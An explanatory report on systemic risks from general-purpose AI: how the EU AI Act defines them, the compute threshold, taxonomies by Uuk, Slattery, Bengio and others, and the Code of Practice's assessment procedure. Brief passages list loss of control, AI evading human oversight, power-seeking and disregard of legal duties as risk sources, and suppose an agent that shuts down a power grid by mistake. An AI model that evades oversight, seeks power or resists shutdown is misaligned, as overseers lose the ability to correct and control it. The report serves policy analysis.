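# Systemic risks from general-purpose AI: power concentration, security threats and the amplification of weapons of mass destruction

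## What systemic risk means and what the three categories cover

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can competently do many kinds of task, and companies can build them into many products. Systemic risks from these models are risks of harm on the scale of a whole society or economy. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gave the phrase this legal meaning, and researchers have adopted it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) uses this meaning to sort the risks described in 86 academic documents into 13 categories. Three of these concern the concentration of power, threats to national and international security, and weapons of mass destruction.

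### A term from banking

Economists were writing about systemic risk long before anyone applied the term to AI. The standard example is the bank runs of the 1930s. When a local bank failed, its creditors, including other banks, lost money, and frightened depositors elsewhere withdrew their savings, so banks that had been sound a week earlier failed too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces how this picture developed into a definition. One of the most cited versions, by Kaufman and Scott, contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its individual parts.

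The idea reached policymakers with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, in which a committee of central banks looked at how banks settle payments with one another. After the 2008 crash, the EU defined systemic risk in financial law as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz stressed how one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. On this view, a loss of any size is not systemic if it stays inside one bank.

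The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more broadly than finance does. A harm qualifies mainly because of its size and spread, and it need not involve a chain of failing institutions. An attack with a biological weapon that killed hundreds of thousands of people would be a clear case, even if every bank, hospital and power station kept working. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this departure from financial usage but accept it because they think the first comprehensive AI law is likely to set precedents elsewhere. Some of the older meaning survives in Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, which includes a chain reaction that could affect up to an entire city among its examples of systemic risk.

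### The legal definition, condition by condition

The Act's definition of systemic risk depends on several other definitions, including that of risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose one kind of accident has a 1-in-10 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10,000 people, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would kill a million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths a year in both cases, but the Act does not prescribe multiplication, so a regulator could still reasonably worry more about the second. Disagreements about AI and weapons of mass destruction are usually about the probability of harm and how much AI adds to it, and rarely about the severity.

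A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. "Wide range" is vague, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules gives a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. That much computation is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large set of data.

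A model is also different from the product people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT was the system around it. The Act attaches systemic risk to the model, which may be used in hundreds of systems from different companies.

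Systemic risk comes in Article 3(65), which Hacker and colleagues break into three conditions. A risk has to meet all of them.

First, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a better model appears. The meaning of "specific" is also not obvious. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that on the best reading of the current text, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if it is markedly higher in them than in less advanced ones. Very few risks would qualify if the type of risk had to be wholly absent from older models, which can already give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation.

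Their example, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, relies on the idea of uplift. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as textbooks and search engines. A model that correctly answers a question anyone can look up in a minute provides almost no uplift. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary tools, 30% with an older model and 50% with the newest one. The older model's uplift is 10 percentage points and the newest one's is 30. The 20-point difference between them is what matters for the legal question, while the full 30 points matter for judging how dangerous the newest model is in absolute terms.

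The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harmful effects on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. These effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a regulator can call a risk systemic before any harm occurs.

The remaining condition is that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies building on the model to their customers. Products built on a model may inherit its dangerous abilities or serious flaws.

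A hypothetical new model that finds security holes in software far better than any earlier one would pose a risk that meets all three conditions. The ability is new to the most advanced models, attacks on hospitals or power stations are a foreseeable effect on public security, and the ability can spread to every coding tool that uses the model. The risk from a model that writes scam emails about as well as its predecessors from two years earlier would fail the first condition, even if the scams did a great deal of damage.

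### The compute threshold

Regulators cannot easily tell whether a model matches "the most advanced", so the Act provides a shortcut based on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 of these operations, or ten million billion billion.

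Developers can challenge the presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. It can then argue that the model is less capable than expected from its compute or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

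Training compute is a sensible first filter because it tracks ability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, points to its link with scores on standard tests. But few developers publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed exceeded the threshold. It put OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly twice the threshold and xAI's Grok-3 at 46 times. It thought another 22 models were unlikely to exceed the threshold but could not rule it out. Where Epoch AI had to infer compute from test scores, its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, could fall on either side of the threshold.

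The number of models above a fixed threshold also keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models over 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of those will be well behind the leaders, so the Commission will have to either raise the threshold, as the Act allows, or oversee many models that are no longer especially advanced. In either case, crossing the threshold is weak evidence of any particular danger, such as the ability to help someone attack a power grid, because it shows only that the developer used a lot of compute in training.

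The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone obligations for a different group of "high-risk" systems and to add some prohibitions, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The amendments did not change the definitions of general-purpose AI model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, as the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page shows.

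### Risks and their sources

Uuk and colleagues distinguish between harms and their sources, which discussions of AI risk often conflate. They define a source of risk as a factor that causes or contributes to a harm, and they list 50, including opaque models and dependence on a few providers.

One entry on the list is "dangerous development races", where competitive pressure leads developers to neglect safety. For example, a company racing a competitor to release a model might skip the tests that would have revealed how well the model could break into computer networks. A hostile government might then use the model to shut down a neighbour's electricity supply. In this case, the race is a source of risk, and the attack it helped make possible is the harm.

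Separating the sources of risk from the risks themselves affects how much a piece of evidence is worth. Proof that companies are racing does not show that anyone will be harmed, because the companies might still test carefully, or the tests might find nothing. One source can also lead to several harms, as when a race produces an untested model that helps with weapons and also leaves the winner with an alarming amount of power. The review is not fully consistent about this distinction, since it treats development races and geopolitical competition as sources but includes arms races in a risk category.

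### Power, security and "warfare"

The review's category "Power" is the concentration of "military, economic, or political power" in the hands of those who possess or control AI or technologies that AI makes possible. This would happen if, for example, one company's models did so much of a country's work that its government no longer dared to regulate the company. The definition covers states as well as firms, and it applies even if no one breaks the law. It sets no threshold for how much concentration is too much, which is a gap because any expensive technology brings some concentration.

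"Security" covers "international and national security threats, including cyber warfare, arms races, and geopolitical instability". An example is a state using AI to find and exploit weaknesses in another state's water or electricity systems faster than the defenders can repair them. This is the broadest of the three categories because it includes both discrete events, such as cyberattacks, and geopolitical instability, which may last for decades and have many causes besides AI.

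The third category, "Warfare", is about AI amplifying the "effectiveness/failures of nuclear, chemical, biological, and radiological weapons". For example, a model might help a small group make a biological weapon that the group could not otherwise have made. The word "failures" brings in accidents too. An AI system that mistook a harmless signal for a missile launch could contribute to an unintended nuclear war. Recital 110 of the Act places more emphasis on access, mentioning the ways AI can lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using such weapons. "Weapons amplification" is a more accurate name than "Warfare", and it can cover all of these routes.

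The review's labels can mislead. "Warfare" includes only CBRN weapons, so it excludes a war fought with AI-guided drones and ordinary explosives. Arms races and cyber warfare, which most people would expect to find under "Warfare", are under "Security". A case can also move between categories. For example, a crisis between two nuclear-armed states starts under "Security" but moves to "Warfare" once AI affects whether missiles are launched.

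Uuk and colleagues describe the risks discussed in the academic literature and explicitly decline to judge whether any of them are plausible, so a category's inclusion in their review is not evidence that the danger is real.

### What could count as evidence

Judging how plausible a risk is requires other evidence: theoretical arguments, expert judgement, measurements, tests of models, trials with human participants, simulations, and records of attacks and accidents. How useful each is depends heavily on the risk category.

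Cyberattacks are the easiest of these risks to study, because researchers can let a model attack a practice network and investigators can examine the traces that real attacks leave. There have been very few nuclear crises, and no experiment would be acceptable, so researchers rely on war games and expert judgment. For biological weapons, nobody can responsibly test the complete path from an idea to an attack, but researchers can test a model's knowledge or have novices carry out harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. These tests measure the uplift AI provides on some of the steps, while its effect on the others is much disputed.

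Analysts studying power concentration can count chips, money and market share, but these are the means of power, and the worry is about how that power is used. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic harms, like climate change, tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. Incident databases are therefore not much help either, because a government's slow loss of control over a company it depends on, unlike a cyberattack, has no obvious date to record.

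## How reviews of the literature sort the risks

Researchers have published dozens of lists of AI risks, and the lists categorize risks differently. One well-known scheme counts an AI-assisted cyberattack as a systemic risk, but another does not. Surveys and policies often use an existing list, so they merge or leave out the same risks it does.

### How Uuk and colleagues built their list

Uuk and colleagues studied how academics describe systemic risks from AI. They took their search terms from the AI Act and from eight papers found in a quick first look at the literature, then tried out two searches. The first accepted any document that mentioned AI and contained a pair of words such as "systemic" and "risk", even if the two words weren't next to each other, so a medical paper that mentioned AI, systemic inflammation and the risk of stroke could have matched. The second required fixed phrases,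 such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm".

In May 2024, three reviewers compared two searches by judging the titles of recent results from Web of Science, Scopus and the law database MyHein. About 13% of the first search's results looked relevant, compared with 25% of the second's, so the team used the second.

That search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and settled their disagreements by discussion. This left 112 documents to check in full. The team rejected 26 of them, usually because they did not discuss risks, and kept 86.

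From these 86 documents the team drew up its 13 categories. Besides power, security and warfare, they are:

- control (AI systems acting against human interests)
- democracy
- discrimination
- economy
- environment
- fundamental rights
- governance (regulation and oversight failing on a large scale)
- harms to non-humans, including any AI capable of suffering
- information
- irreversible change to social structures, norms and relationships

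Uuk and colleagues list the 50 sources of risk separately and do not say which source contributes to which category. The links in this table are therefore an interpretation, based on the review's one-line descriptions.

| Category | Sources that plausibly feed it |
|---|---|
| Power | Winner-take-all dynamics; dependency on providers; surveillance capabilities; AI in totalitarian regimes; widespread use of persuasion tools |
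| Security | Geopolitical competition for superiority; dangerous development races; high-speed AI operations; limitations in adversarial robustness; centralised platforms deployed at scale |
| Warfare | Ability to enhance and modify pathogens; terrorist access; dual-use nature; weaponisation capabilities; automation bias |

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, belongs under "Warfare" because that category includes failures, such as an officer believing a false missile warning. Many sources of risk could go in more than one row. Winner-take-all dynamics, for example, concentrate power by giving a few companies or states a large advantage, but they also give governments a strong reason to join an arms race. The review would probably count "model design enabling power-seeking" under "Control" rather than as a source of power concentration, because it is about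 AI systems that seek power for themselves.

Only one of the 50 sources on the list, the ability to modify pathogens, concerns a particular kind of weapon. The list omits the ability to find and exploit software flaws, even though the review's definition of "Security" includes cyber warfare and Recital 110 of the AI Act explicitly mentions the discovery of vulnerabilities.

### What a rapid review can show

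The review is good evidence that academics discuss these 13 kinds of risk, but much weaker evidence of how much they discuss each one, because it does not report how many of the 86 documents mention each category.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge most of the limitations of their work. They describe it as a rapid review, with more thorough coding still to come. Many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. The search was limited to English, and deciding which papers looked relevant was partly subjective. For example, they rejected a paper titled "Space War and AI", giving as their reason that it did not discuss risks.

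The list of included documents shows that the search missed a lot. Of the eight papers that supplied the search terms, only one, by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, is among the final 86. The other seven were preprints or institutional reports, which the three databases probably cover poorly. Much of the writing on AI risk appears in those forms, so a risk missing from the 13 categories may still be discussed in the literature.

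Second, much of the material is old. Of the 86 documents, 52 date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The review's title refers to general-purpose AI, but its search terms included plain "artificial intelligence", and many of its documents are about AI in general or hypothetical future systems, including one on the danger of finding alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

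The count of 50 sources is also a little high, because some similar entries are counted separately. Examples are "ability to persuade" and "widespread use of persuasion tools", and "AI objectives misaligned with human intentions" and "indifference to human values".

Uuk and colleagues planned to refine the categories over several rounds and publish a new version. The preprint's record lists only the original version, submitted on 24 November 2024, so the 13 categories are still a first draft.

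### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that collects existing classifications of AI risk and splits them into separate entries. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The project is not fully independent of the review by Uuk and colleagues, since Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery are co-authors of both.

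The team had hoped to merge the existing schemes into one but could not, because some sorted risks by how they come about and others by what goes wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of "diffusion of responsibility", a broad cause that does not match narrower categories such as "misuse" or "noisy training data". The Repository therefore classifies every risk twice, once by its cause and once by what goes wrong.

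The classification by cause covers whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the AI was deployed. When the database held 1,612 risks, the coders had attributed 41% to AI systems and 39% to humans, and had classed 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They recorded each risk as the original document presented it, without filling in gaps. As a result, 20% of the entries have no clear cause and 31% have no clear intent, which suggests that a lot of writing on AI risk is vague about who or what would cause the harm and whether it would be deliberate.

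The classification by domain has seven broad areas, such as privacy and security, misinformation, and malicious actors and misuse. These divide into 24 subdomains. The three categories examined in depth here look quite different in this scheme:

- Cyberattacks and weapons share one subdomain, which covers malware, autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. It joins part of Uuk and colleagues' "Security" to most of their "Warfare", and it adds the AI-guided drones that "Warfare" leaves out.
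- Power centralisation is a subdomain of its own, together with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.
- Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, is another. Uuk and colleagues have no single place for races.

Geopolitical instability has no obvious subdomain. Accidental nuclear war does not fit with the other weapons risks, because their subdomain covers malicious use. A false missile warning would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", alongside much more ordinary malfunctions.

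Separating power from competition makes sense, since a race can be fierce without leaving anyone dominant, and a monopolist has no rivals to race. Merging cyberattacks with weapons is harder to defend, because the two differ in who can carry them out, how often they happen and how researchers can study them. Studies that use the scheme also combine the two. *Unmitigated?* (2026) uses it to sort large companies' responses to AI risks, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to rate all 24 subdomains. A high score for "weapons and cyberattacks" does not show which of the two the experts had in mind.

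### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science for governments and has an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Only effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy count as systemic.

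Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society, and they note that the EU uses the word differently. Their definition would cover a gradual loss of skill among doctors. In one study they cite, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The definition would not cover an engineered pandemic that killed millions, because somebody would have misused AI to cause it.

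This edition has no section on power concentration. The previous one, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed "market concentration and single points of failure" among six systemic risks. It focused mainly on the risk that hospitals and banks might depend on the same few models, so that one bug could disrupt them all at once. That is narrower than Uuk and colleagues' "Power" category, which covers what the owners of AI could do with their position.

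The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It explains that this excludes earlier topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but it does not mention market concentration among its examples. Parts of the subject survive elsewhere:

- Dependence on a few models is now in the chapter on risk management, as one of the difficulties facing policymakers.
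- Competition between companies and between countries is in the same chapter, under market failures.
- The section on cyberattacks has a box on tampering, which warns that a small group could gain covert influence over highly capable models by interfering with their development.

In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw names concentration of power as one of the edition's topics, but the table of contents does not list it as a risk.

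Nuclear and radiological weapons have no section either. The report says that its survey is not exhaustive and that inclusion does not imply a risk is likely. But *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the first edition for saying little about how complete its lists were or how they were chosen, and that criticism still partly applies. The 2026 edition mentions "extensive consultation" about its scope, whereas Uuk and colleagues published their search terms and the reason for every late rejection. Outsiders can therefore check how they arrived at their list, though it may be rougher.

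### Earlier schemes

The division into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects had a precedent in a 2023 report from the think tank interface, which sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. A more recent framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

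In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted societal-scale harms by who would be accountable. According to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026), they considered harms arising from intentional misuse, unintended interactions and misaligned systems. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also in 2023, sorted catastrophic risks by type of cause: malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI.

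*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts biological and cyber risks under misuse, and power concentration under systemic risks that accumulate over time. A separate chapter covers race dynamics, accidents and indifference.

### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a government uses an AI model to break into the computers that control a neighbouring country's power grid and cuts off the electricity for a week in winter. People die in unheated homes and in hospitals whose generators run out of fuel. The company that developed the model had skipped some of its safety tests to release it before a competitor. Every scheme for sorting risks has a category for this attack, but each category obscures some part of what happened.

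| Scheme | Where the attack goes | What that hides |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Security, as cyber warfare | The company's race to release, which is in the separate list of sources with no link to the attack |
| Slattery and colleagues | By domain, cyberattacks and weapons; by cause, human, intentional and after deployment | Whether the attacker was a state or a criminal gang |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, under cyberattacks | The rivalry between the two states, and the wider effects of the blackout on society |
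| Critch and Russell | Intentional misuse, with the attacking state responsible | The target and the method, since the same state's propaganda would look much the same |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Either malicious use or an AI race | Whichever of the two the analyst did not pick |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misuse, under cyber risk | The race, which belongs to a different chapter |

Small changes to the story can move it to another category. If the government had only told an AI agent to map the grid's weaknesses, and the agent had shut the grid down by mistake, the blackout and the deaths would be the same. But the Repository would probably record the cause as an AI system acting unintentionally, and Bengio and colleagues would have good reason to call it a malfunction.

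Or the attacker might threaten to attack again unless its neighbour accepted a humiliating trade deal. If the threat worked, the attack would have shifted political power towards a state that controls advanced AI, which is close to Uuk and colleagues' definition of "Power".

The version that is hardest to classify has no attacker. Many AI systems might jointly manage a grid and fail together because of how they interact, even if each behaves reasonably on its own. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) identified risks of this kind in smart grids, which use computers to balance supply and demand. The Repository can classify this case because it has a subdomain for risks from multiple AI systems. Uuk and colleagues list a relevant source of risk, "risks from network interconnectivity", but none of their 13 categories clearly covers the accidental failure of essential infrastructure. This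 omission is odd because such a collapse is the part of the example closest to what economists originally meant by systemic risk. Recital 110 also mentions this harm, as "disruptions of critical sectors".

Better categories may not be able to fix all of this. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* says it is unclear how much more coherent a taxonomy could become, even for its own narrow subject.

### Overlap and double counting

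Overlapping categories cause problems when people count the risks in each one. The Repository has one subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons and another for AI with dangerous capabilities, which include cyber-offence and weapons development. Saeri and colleagues explain that the first is for harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon, while the second is for capabilities that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They accept that an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could plausibly fit both, but the Repository's coders had to choose the single most relevant place for each risk.

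Even when each database entry is filed in only one place, people can still count the same disaster under two categories. An analyst might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% for weapons and cyberattacks and at 5% for dangerous capabilities, while mainly imagining the same engineered pandemic both times. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be not much more than 5%, but adding the two figures would give 10%, nearly twice as much.

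The number of entries in a category is a poor guide to its importance because many frameworks describe the same dangers, so the 1,725 risks in the Repository overlap. A framework that lists malware, phishing and data theft separately also contributes three entries, while one that groups them contributes only one.

How common a risk appears in the literature depends on how it is counted. In the 65-framework version, Slattery and colleagues found that competitive dynamics made up 1% of the entries but appeared in 21% of the documents. Power centralisation made up 4% of entries and appeared in 41% of documents, while cyberattacks and weapons made up 5% and appeared in 57%. The share of documents better measures how widely a concern is held, because it does not depend on how finely each author divides the subject, but neither figure measures how likely the harm is.

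### Harms, causes or actors

Whether to sort risks by harm, cause or actor depends on what the categories are for. A hospital preparing for a blackout needs to know how long it might last and has little use for the attacker's identity. A developer deciding what to test before release needs to know about causes, such as whether its model can break into control systems. A government choosing between sanctions and a police investigation most needs to know who the actor is.

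The best solution is probably to give each risk several labels instead of looking for a single right place for it. The grid attack would have one label for the harm (deaths and loss of electricity), others for the causes (the model's hacking ability and the skipped tests) and another for the actor (a state). The Repository's two classifications partly do this, but its label for the actor distinguishes only between humans and AI, and its domains still mix harms with causes. Using several labels takes more work and requires details that many of the original documents don't provide.

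If one kind of label has to come first, it should be the harm, because causes and actors matter mainly through the harm they lead to. All three categories examined here would then need to be restated as harms. "Warfare" would become the deaths that follow from an attack or accident, and "Security" would become the damage from cyberattacks and from any conflicts that arms races make more likely.

"Power" is the hardest to translate. Concentrated power might lead to repression, exploitation or little harm, depending on who holds it and what restrains them. A developer can test whether a model helps with hacking, but can't run a similar test for whether the model will make someone too powerful. That may be one reason the EU's Code of Practice doesn't include power concentration among its four specified systemic risks, which Hacker and colleagues list as CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and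 harmful manipulation.

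## Which risks laws and company policies cover

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's brief duties into a procedure that developers can follow. Independent experts drafted it over nine months. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the last draft before the final text, followed three rounds of consultation that brought in 1,117 written submissions. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Other companies must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI backed the Code in July, while Meta refused to sign.

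The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. Its Appendix 1 determines which risks signatories must look for and which they can never skip.

### Appendix 1, layer by layer

The appendix starts with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These come directly from the Act's definition and overlap considerably. An engineered pandemic, for example, would belong to at least three. The appendix also gives examples that signatories must draw on when listing a model's possible risks, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to privacy, democratic processes and non-human welfare. The examples also include "concentration of power", but the appendix does not define it.

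The next layer is about the nature of a risk. Its three essential characteristics repeat the three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Six more characteristics strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic:

- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
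- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code sets no minimum number of these. A biological attack would have nearly all of them. The case for treating power concentration as a systemic risk is weaker because it usually builds up slowly, though it may be very hard to reverse.

The third layer lists 37 possible sources of risk in three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or evading human oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do, including "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. Affordances are what its configuration and surroundings make possible, such as access to tools or weak supervision. A model that is good at hacking is a reason for caution, but an incident is much more likely if the model also tends to ignore legal limits and has access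 to the internet.

Uuk and colleagues list 50 sources of systemic risk, including dangerous development races and geopolitical competition. The Code's list omits both, although it includes a model's own "power-seeking".

The last layer contains the four specified systemic risks, which signatories must always assess:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
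- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

For CBRN and cyber offence, the Code specifically includes uplift to malicious actors, either by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or by significantly increasing the impact they could have.

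### From identifying a risk to accepting it

A signatory first writes a framework, a document that explains how it will manage systemic risks. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model in the EU. The full assessment then goes as follows:

1. The developer lists the risks that could stem from its model, decides which are systemic, and adds the four specified risks regardless of the result.
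2. It writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
3. It analyses each risk. This involves testing the model, gathering other evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, and mapping the pathways from the model's abilities to the harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance.
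5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.

The criteria in step 4 are usually risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The tiers are a kind of capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

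Suppose a developer decides that a model reaches its first cyber tier if it completes 50% of a set of practice attacks. Testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do, so the developer adds a safety margin of 10 percentage points and treats the tier as starting at 40%. A new model that completes 43% would then be treated as having reached the tier. The developer might limit access to vetted users, and it would have to show that this made the risk acceptable.

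By the time of release, the developer must also give the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, a report justifying its decision. Companies publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which CSET criticises as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

The biggest weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody has agreed on a similar figure for AI, and it would be hard to check whether a model met one. Setting risk tiers in advance makes it more awkward for a company to relax its standards when a profitable model is ready. But companies can revise their frameworks, including the tiers, as long as they record what changed and why.

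Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies also have to decide who oversees risks, who manages them, who monitors them and who provides assurance that the process works. These duties were unclear enough that the Commission's DG CNECT published a report on how to interpret them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

### How the three categories fare

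Of the three risks, the appendix covers weapons amplification most fully. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes accidents as well as attacks. Security threats are only partly covered, since cyber offence is a specified risk but arms races and geopolitical instability do not appear. Power concentration is listed only as an example of a risk to consider.

A developer must define capability tiers for CBRN and cyber offence, even if it thinks its model is harmless. For power concentration, it can conclude that the risk is not systemic and stop there, although it has to describe its reasoning to the AI Office. If it concludes that the risk is systemic, it can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

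The earlier drafts did not include power concentration or arms races on the compulsory list either. The first draft, from November 2024, listed early versions of the final four risks, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. Automated research later became one of the sources of risk. Discrimination stayed on the list in the second draft, but the third made it optional.

Hacker and colleagues describe the final list as a compromise. Some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted to give equal attention to fundamental rights, where harm might come sooner and affect many vulnerable people. Including rights would have made it harder for companies to predict their costs. Hacker and colleagues call the omission of fundamental rights a significant gap and doubt that companies will take seriously the option of assessing them.

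The Code bases its four risks on the earlier layers of the appendix, on international approaches and on Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities but not the concentration of power. The procedure is also poorly suited to power concentration, because a company's power depends on its money, chips and customers as well as its model's abilities, and because the company would be judging itself. These are good reasons to doubt that the procedure could control power concentration, but they don't show that the risk is small.

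The Act also has a large gap in its coverage of states. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. According to Recital 24, this is because the EU treaties leave national security to member states and international law is a more suitable basis for regulating lethal force.

The exclusion depends on how a system is used. A developer that sells the same model to banks and to a defence ministry still has to assess it for the civilian market, but the ministry's purely military system is outside the EU AI Act. An AI system built only to detect missile launches would be exempt, however dangerous a false alarm might be. Much of what Uuk and colleagues call "Security" and some of what they call "Warfare" is therefore not covered by the Act.

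### Should the duties stop at the most advanced models?

Hacker and colleagues think the Act makes a conceptual mistake by tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because older and smaller models can also do widespread damage. Their examples include image models, well behind the frontier, that people use to make fake nude pictures, and ageing AI in banks, where accumulated technical problems cause recurring failures.

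Because the law ties systemic risk to "the most advanced" models, a model could also stop counting as systemically risky when a competitor released a better one, even if just as many people were using it in the same ways. If progress stalled and dozens of models reached the same level, it would be unclear which ones qualified.

A deeper objection is that the danger may not come from any single model. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels of systemic risk:

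- one model that many organisations rely on, so that its errors spread to all of them
- several models that fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data
- a model embedded in a large platform, where recommendation algorithms amplify its output
- a model embedded in an institution such as a police force or a bank

If ten banks use different trading models trained on similar data, each model could pass its own safety tests, yet all ten could sell the same assets on the same morning. Assessing the models one at a time could easily miss this risk. The Code lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, but each developer assesses only its own model, usually without seeing inside the others.

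Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act in this respect. Its systemic risk duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. A user threshold alone wouldn't be enough for AI, because a model with few users could still help someone make a weapon.

In a statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, the Code's chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They favored this narrow scope, arguing that the Act's definition covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it, use measures other than compute or make it easier for companies to contest their status.

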